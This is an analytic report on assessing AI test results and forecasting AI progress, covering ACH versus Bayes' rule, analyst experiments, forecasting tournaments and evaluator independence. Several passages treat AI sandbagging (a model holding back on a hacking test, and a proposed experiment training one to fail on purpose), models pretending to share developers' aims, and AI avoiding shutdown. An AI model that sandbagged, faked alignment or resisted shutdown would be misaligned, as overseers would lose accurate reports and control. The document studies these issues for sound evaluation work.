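| Chance of doing well on the public test | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of mentioning a test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Final probability (rounded) | 61% | 23% | 15% | 2% |
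| Final probability if all four start at 25% | 20% | 18% | 59% | 3% |

For a lack of ability, the product is 0.60 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.0583. The four products add up to 0.0958, so the final probability is 0.0583 / 0.0958, or about 61 per cent.

If all four explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the same answer as ACH. This is because the ACH tally leaves out starting probabilities, which in effect treats the explanations as equally likely at the start. With the more realistic starting figures, the evidence still triples the probability of holding back, from 5 to 15 per cent. But a lack of ability started out twelve times as likely and remains much more probable.

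The result depends on a starting probability that nobody knows well. If sandbagging starts at 15 per cent and a lack of ability at 50, the updated probabilities are 38 and 42 per cent, which are too close to favour either explanation. An assessor who uses Bayes' rule can at least tell the reader that the verdict depends on how common sandbagging is.

The tally also loses information because it counts only negative ratings. The model's remark about a test is twice as likely if the model was holding back, but it has no effect on the ACH totals. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives a starker example. One explanation has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while its rival has one +1, three zeros and one −1. The rival wins because its negative total is smaller, even though almost nothing supports it.

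Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also reverse the ranking. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against explanation A, giving it a total of −5, and that three items count more strongly against B. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and ranks A first. One who uses it sparingly gives B −3 and ranks B first, and one in between gives B −5, which is a tie. An analyst can also change a total by splitting one piece of evidence into two rows, and ACH has no rule against this.

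The table can still help the developer choose a next test whose result would differ between the leading explanations. The developer could train the model briefly on solved examples of similar tasks and then test it on new ones. Suppose the model's score has a 70 per cent chance of rising sharply if the model was poorly elicited or holding back, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. A sharp rise would cut the probability that the model lacks the ability from 61 to 19 per cent, and without one the probability would increase to 81 per cent. The test would not separate poor elicitation from holding back, but that matters less for a decision about release because the model can do the tasks in both cases.

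### Experiments with analysts and graduates

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half of the analysts to train in the method and then use it on a problem. The other half used any approach they liked and had their training afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent if the characteristics are assumed to be independent.

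The ACH group's answers were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, compared with 33 for random answers. Each group had only 25 people, so chance could explain the difference between the groups. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 in the ACH group and 154 in the other. The ACH group was not significantly better at ranking the tribes either, though ranking explanations is the main purpose of ACH.

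ACH did help analysts recognise which evidence was useful. Their ratings of the 12 characteristics correlated at 0.68 with the characteristics' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Within the ACH group, however, the people who judged the evidence well were no more accurate in their final probabilities. This suggests that filling in the table helps, but that analysts go wrong when they combine the ratings.

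Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the same 50 analysts had used the information. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports their finding that analysts using ACH were less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account. This is the same mistake as in the hacking example, where the tally left out how likely each explanation was at the start. The finding helps explain the 2018 result but is not a second test of it, because the data come from the same experiment.

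Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence because critics could object that real analysts rarely have exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. In each case, a background check described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants' claims came with Admiralty grades. The participants had already assigned their own probability to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could calculate the answer each person's figures implied.

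The participants' answers differed from the implied ones by about 31 percentage points on average, and ACH did not significantly change this error. The cases came in pairs with the same evidence but the two roles reversed, so a consistent person would have reversed the probabilities too. ACH users were off by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave evidence no better than a coin toss about a third of the weight they gave perfectly reliable evidence.

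They misread the Admiralty grades, and others who use the grades could make the same mistake. They treated F as a mildly bad mark, when it means the source has no reliability rating. On average, they thought a "possibly true" claim from a source graded F had a 44 per cent chance of being accurate.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in people without an intelligence background. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce it. Mandel is an author of most of the recent studies that measured the quality of probabilities, so they are not fully independent evidence.

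### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers afterwards. First they adjusted each person's probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100 per cent. An analyst who had answered 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, for example, lost 5 points from each. This recalibration cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead cut it to 13.

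Averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original figure. Groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging.

These gains are partly due to the problem the analysts were given. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the average recalibrated analyst. Averaging pulls answers towards the middle, and it reduced the error of random answers about as much as the error of the analysts' answers. On a problem where one explanation was almost certain, it would make answers less accurate. But averaging also brought out some real knowledge, because larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not.

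AI assessors could copy the procedure with little effort. Three of them would privately write down a probability for each explanation of the failed hacking test, scale their figures to add up to 100 per cent, and take the average. Averaging would not correct the error if all three relied on the same mistaken report.

### The case for structured techniques

Reviewers disagree about ACH more than about brainstorming or devil's advocacy. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which draws on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, reports moderate to strong evidence for all three. Other reviewers accept the evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but find none for ACH. Mandel and colleagues reject Stephen Coulthart's favourable 2017 verdict on ACH. They object that the studies of ACH were often small or lacked a proper control group, and that hardly any measured accuracy.

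Even the dissertation has a finding against the tally. In its review and in an experiment with 21 graduate students, weighing the evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against an explanation.

Support for the other two techniques is also limited. The dissertation found that working face to face makes people less creative, so team members should probably list ideas separately before pooling them. It also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which favours devil's advocacy. However, Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate did not make people genuinely reconsider their original view and sometimes made them more confident in it. That may be because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part.

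Supporters of structured techniques also argue, independently of these experiments, that a written procedure lets readers see how the analysts reached their conclusion, and that colleagues can review the procedure and try different assumptions. They add that real problems are messier than a puzzle about fictional tribes.

The first argument is right that an ACH table makes reasoning transparent. A reader who disagrees with the −2 for a broken test can change that cell and see how the result changes. But a table of probabilities allows the same thing and also shows the starting probabilities, which an ACH table leaves out. Transparency is therefore a reason to write the reasoning down, but it doesn't justify counting inconsistencies.

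Mandel and colleagues accept that their problem was unrealistic, but see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should help with a harder one. This argument is convincing for the tally, whose faults remain when the evidence is vague, but less so for the first step of ACH, listing possible explanations. Both experiments gave participants a complete list, so they could not show whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would have missed. Finding such explanations could be its main benefit when an AI system fails a test, since testers who never suspect the answer key will not check it. The participants also worked alone, whereas agencies often use ACH in groups.

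Finished intelligence papers offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Artner and colleagues read 63 of them from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen mentioned or visibly used a structured technique, and these generally covered a wider range of outcomes and better separated assumptions from judgements. But the reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right, and analysts who choose to use a technique may be more careful anyway. All 18 were also mainly about mysteries. Assessing an existing AI model is closer to solving a puzzle, and for puzzles the reviewers suggest diagnostic techniques such as an assumptions check.

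### Team A and Team B

A competing team can challenge a judgement more thoroughly than a single devil's advocate, provided its members are open to more than one answer. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts (Team B) write their own assessments of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret intelligence as the agency's analysts (Team A). Members of a presidential advisory board had pressed for the exercise because they believed the CIA was underrating the Soviet threat. They had some grounds for this belief, as the agency had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s.

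Two of the outside panels dealt with technical subjects, missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives. Its organisers chose members who already took a darker view of those objectives than the CIA did. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and that the CIA had consistently missed this.

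Some of the panel's claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the country had fewer than half that many. When the panel found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that one might already be in service. An AI assessor who reasoned like this would take every test a model failed as a sign that the model was hiding its ability.

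The panel's members would probably have disagreed with the CIA whatever the files contained, so their disagreement was weak evidence that the CIA was wrong. Disagreement from a panel whose members all think AI companies exaggerate, or all think the companies conceal dangers, would be weak evidence for the same reason. Whoever appoints such a panel should choose knowledgeable people from both sides of the dispute, and could run the exercise as an adversarial collaboration.

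The technique remains in use. One of the papers that Artner and colleagues read was a Team A/Team B exercise on a foreign country's political future. They liked that it developed both views in full instead of offering a bland compromise. But the paper did not explain whether the analysts really disagreed or were only playing roles, and it named no indicators that would show which team was proving right.

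### Adding forecasts

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (May 2026), proposes adding forecasting to the existing techniques rather than replacing them. Analysts would use probabilities, explicit measures of uncertainty and carefully designed questions in methods such as scenario planning and red-team analysis.

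*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, sets out one way to do this. Planners write scenarios and break them down into driving forces and observable signals. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers, and forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. The planners revise the scenarios as the forecasts change or events settle the questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar process, based partly on structured analytic techniques.

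A team worried about open-weight models might ask whether one will complete The Last Ones in at least half of its runs by 1 June 2027. The team could treat this event as an indicator and only watch for it. To make a forecast, the team would also estimate how likely the event is, and it could later check its record over many such questions. Forecasting would not correct a bad ACH table unless the analysts also replaced the tally with probabilities.

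Getting agencies to use the forecasts may be harder than producing them. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) describes how US agencies struggled to bring crowd forecasts into their analytic products. Yet Mandel and colleagues note that a classified prediction market had beaten conventional analysis.

None of the experiments described above involved assessing an AI system, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* illustrates its method with a map of forecasting questions about how AI agents will change the field, but the map does not test the method. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk, but that is a different task from explaining a test result.

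Researchers could test analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more easily on AI than on foreign governments, because they can create cases whose answers they know. They could train one model to fail on purpose, give another too few tokens, corrupt the answer key for a third, and choose a fourth that is too weak for the tasks. Assessors would receive the records of all four without knowing which was which. Half would use ACH and half would write down a probability for each explanation. The researchers would then count how often each group judged the true explanation most likely.

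## How well do experts and forecasters predict AI progress?

To score a forecast, an assessor needs a question with a definite answer and a probability that the forecaster wrote down in advance. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scores

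(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens, and

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. If she believes 80 per cent and reports it, she expects to score 0.16. If she exaggerates and reports 100 per cent, she expects 0.20.

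A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about eight in ten of the events they give an 80 per cent chance should occur. Checking this takes many questions, and good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

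Assessors also need a baseline to compare a score with, such as a no-change forecast, which assumes that a quantity will stay where it is, or a trend forecast, which extends its recent growth. Both take almost no effort to make, so experts who cannot beat them add little to the forecast itself, though their reasoning may still be useful.

Rare events are a problem for any scoring rule. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Suppose it happens once in 50 years. A forecaster who says 2 per cent every year has a total Brier score of 0.98, and one who says zero every year has a score of 1.00. The first forecaster is right about the risk but has the worse record until the catastrophe happens.

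Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate in later years, so they were not just lucky. They typically start with how often similar events have happened, extend existing trends, and revise their probabilities as news arrives. The tournament's questions resolved quickly, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. AI has fewer precedents, and many of the most important questions about it will take years to resolve.

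### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to four outcomes that occurred.

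| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent has a score of 0.84. The scores are close, although the experts thought the event almost four times as likely. The four misses are also weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because language models improved faster than people expected, which affected every question.

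Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. These two simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

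Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat the trend.

People's accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks. An institution therefore cannot use the tournament's results to decide whose estimate of the danger from AI in 2100 to trust.

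### Forecasts for 2025

The most detailed record of short-range AI forecasts comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI, ran for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers from the survey's 421 respondents. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They tended to be early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

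They forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of the year. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, on which a human baseline scores 1. OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer. OpenAI's o3 raised some of the best scores around the time of the survey, and the starting scores below include its results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of median | Error of no-change forecast |
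|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. It was too high there, which may be partly because faulty questions held scores down. Epoch doubted this explanation, but OpenAI's later audit found many faulty questions.

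Some respondents did not extend the existing trend on Cybench, a hacking test. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because the scores would attract scrutiny.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in several areas. They gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and all three levels rose. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

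The largest error was in underestimating revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, against an actual figure of $30.4 billion. But respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did. A no-change forecast of about 0.4 per cent would have been much closer.

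The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new edition of the survey that also covers uplift. The new edition will be a useful second test, since one year of accurate benchmark forecasts could be luck.

### Two forecasts about biology

In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

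Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A model has now met the condition, but these experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5 per cent. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose median estimate for a similar outbreak was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys used different samples and slightly different definitions, but the comparison suggests that people may take a distant threshold more seriously than one that a model has already crossed.

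Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with or without AI. The table shows the median forecast for the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

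This time people expected too much of AI. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The virologists also greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, so much of their error came from underestimating how hard the laboratory work was. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters. The trial shows that forecasters expected too many people to succeed, but it was too small to rule out either figure, so it provides much weaker evidence about whether they overestimated the effect of AI.

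After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy and colleagues described it. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can track how their views change and eventually check whose forecasts were right.

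Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score an AI model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leading models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2's result may have been a smaller advance than it appeared.

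A second forecast was nearly reached within three weeks of the survey opening. In the survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

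The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Extending the trend from 1.5 hours at the 4.5-month doubling time that Eli Lifland had adopted gives about 5.5 hours by the end of December, well above the panel's median.

The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the results are easy to misquote. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year of agreement is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

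Combining the two medians gives a probability of AGI by 2050 of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so the typical expert does not think AGI is more likely than not by then. Judging from the experts' other answers, the probability would pass 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

### A disputed question

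The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid. None described a world in which progress had nearly stopped. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher.

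Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that respondents chose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This answers the logical point, but the list of options could still have led people to treat a large advance as the minimum. To find out, the institute would have to give another group a list with a lower first option. An earlier survey by the institute shows how large such effects can be. Members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of unlikely events. Experts may be less easily swayed, but they could still be affected.

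The second objection was that the institute first reported the answers as probabilities, when respondents had estimated the share of panel members who would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert would answer 23 per cent for "rapid" whether they were almost certain of that share or thought it only a little more likely than others, so the answer does not show how likely they think rapid progress is.

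Murphy defended the method because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective answer. The institute still corrected the wording of the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

### What forecasters can predict

People who follow AI closely predicted most benchmark scores fairly well one year ahead. They did worse on revenue, public opinion and official risk levels. But the panel underestimated two technical measures within weeks or months, and the 2022 forecasters were far off on benchmarks over a longer period.

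Benchmark scores are easier to forecast partly because forecasters can extrapolate from published results. Revenue depends on customers, prices and competitors as well as on AI capabilities. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached one of its risk levels, so a forecaster has to predict what the model will be able to do, how the company will judge it and whether the company will keep the category.

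The exact wording of a threshold can also determine whether an event counts. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

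Out-of-date starting figures explain some of the errors. The 2025 survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on a figure from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly five times in a year, faster than the forecast implied.

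The panel's time-horizon forecast had the same problem. If experts had applied their expected growth to the Mythos result instead of 1.5 hours, they would have forecast about 7 hours. Murphy and colleagues also told respondents that generative AI assisted 2 per cent of US work hours, although a revised estimate was 4.1 per cent. The median forecast for 2030 was 18 per cent, and it might have been higher if respondents had been given the newer figure.

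Another possible explanation is that forecasters borrow base rates from fields that change more slowly than AI. *Hurdles* suggests that successful short-term forecasters may have learned that things usually change less than people expect. This would explain the superforecasters' low numbers for AI in 2022, but not their forecasts for climate technology, which were too optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but the figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

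The forecasters may have expected moderate progress everywhere, which was too little for AI and too much for climate technology. The domain experts expected more progress in both fields, so their better forecasts for AI could be due partly to general optimism about technology.

The results also depend on who volunteers. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that 51 per cent of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, but only 9 per cent of superforecasters had. The expert forecasts may therefore reflect the views of a particular kind of expert. Superforecasters vary too. *Hurdles* notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety expected more from AI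 than the institute's superforecasters did.

There is less evidence that this selection made forecasts worse. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The volunteers as a whole were unusually enthusiastic and still underestimated revenue by almost half, so that error cannot be due to too many sceptics among them.

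### Adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community.

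Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions had to resolve by 2030, so that participants would not have to wait decades to learn who was right.

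Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. She thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it does not, her estimate will rise to 29.7 per cent. These figures are consistent because

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

She cannot know in advance which way her forecast will move, because if she did, she should already have changed it. But she can expect it to move by about 7.5 percentage points on average, which makes the question worth asking.

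A crux can change one person's mind without bringing two people closer together. One of the best cruxes the groups found for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the concerned participants would worry less if it did not, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

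The debate itself also did little to change participants' estimates. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk since GPT-4.

Lack of effort or understanding is unlikely to explain the continued disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament either, and some blamed its written comment threads and wanted calls instead. But the 2023 participants had calls, and their views still barely changed.

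Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

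Despite these results, adversarial collaboration might settle disputes about what a system can do. If one team thinks a model lacks an ability and another thinks the testers used a poor harness, they can agree on a better harness and run the test within weeks, rather than wait until 2030 for a crux to resolve or until 2100 for the final answer. The 2023 project did not centre on a question of this kind, so its failure to produce agreement is only weak evidence about such disputes.

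### Using the forecasts

To forecast a technical measure, an assessor should begin with the latest figure and the trend. People who work with AI can then point out reasons the trend might change, such as a benchmark nearing its maximum. In the 2025 survey, some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum average, an error a specialist could have caught quickly.

Superforecasters are probably more useful than experts for questions about events in the world, especially when the experts have strong feelings about their field. Until recently, an assessor might have adjusted superforecasters' AI forecasts towards faster progress. That correction may no longer be right, because in the spring of 2026 superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. They expected AI to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years before the date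 experts gave.

The median of a mixed group is usually safer than the view of its most impressive member, as with the analysts' averaged judgements in the last section. But a report that gives only the median can hide deep disagreement. Murphy and colleagues report a median chance of 60 per cent that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent, and another quarter put it below 30.

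An assessor can also ask people what a test result would mean before anyone knows the result. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how hypothetical results would affect their predictions of AI progress and its social effects. Asking in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a surprising score afterwards. Given the biology surveys, though, an assessor would be wise to ask again when the result arrives.

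### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores language models on questions about real events. It reports results on the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale on which 50 per cent matches coin-flip guessing and 100 per cent is perfect foresight. The conversion does not change the rankings.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that AI systems now forecast almost as accurately as the best humans and are improving rapidly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* is more cautious, noting that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because a system's accuracy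 on questions about next week may not carry over to questions about the next two years.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update raised the opposite objection, that it compares one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. Medians beat most individuals, so the model looks worse than it would against a single superforecaster. An institution that can afford a whole panel should still compare the model with the panel.

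AI forecasters are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes political forecasts from three AI systems with their written reasons, alongside the median expert forecasts for some of the questions. An assessor could do the same for AI progress and repeat the forecasts whenever a new model appears. The assessor could also cheaply ask a system the same question in ten different wordings to see how much the answer changes.

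Agreement among several AI systems may deserve less confidence than agreement among several people, because models often learn from much of the same text. ForecastBench covers many kinds of events, so a good score on it does not establish that a system can predict AI progress. An assessor can test this ability by recording the system's forecasts for the next set of benchmark results and comparing them with the trend line.

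## Who can be trusted to make the assessment?

Assessors need good methods, but they also need to be able to examine a system properly and to be believed by their readers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic named four conditions that outside evaluators of its most advanced models should meet. Evaluators should have the expertise to analyse a model and to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims. They should also be financially and operationally independent of the developer, have access to the model and to information about its training and safeguards, and be free to publish what they observe.

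No existing body fully meets all four. The table's example of a paid auditor is Faculty, which Anthropic has hired. Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

| Assessor | Access | Expertise | Funding | Freedom to publish | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete | Largest specialist staff | Own revenue | Full, including freedom to omit | Sales, share value, permission to release |
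| Government institutes (CAISI, UK AISI) | Closed models by voluntary agreement; open-weight models freely | Security and testing specialists | Taxes | Own reports, though ministers may add to them | Government policy on industry and rivals |
| METR | By agreement; close to an employee's at Anthropic | AI researchers, but too few | Donations; free access and computing from developers | Own conclusions, with redactions | Needs developers to keep inviting it |
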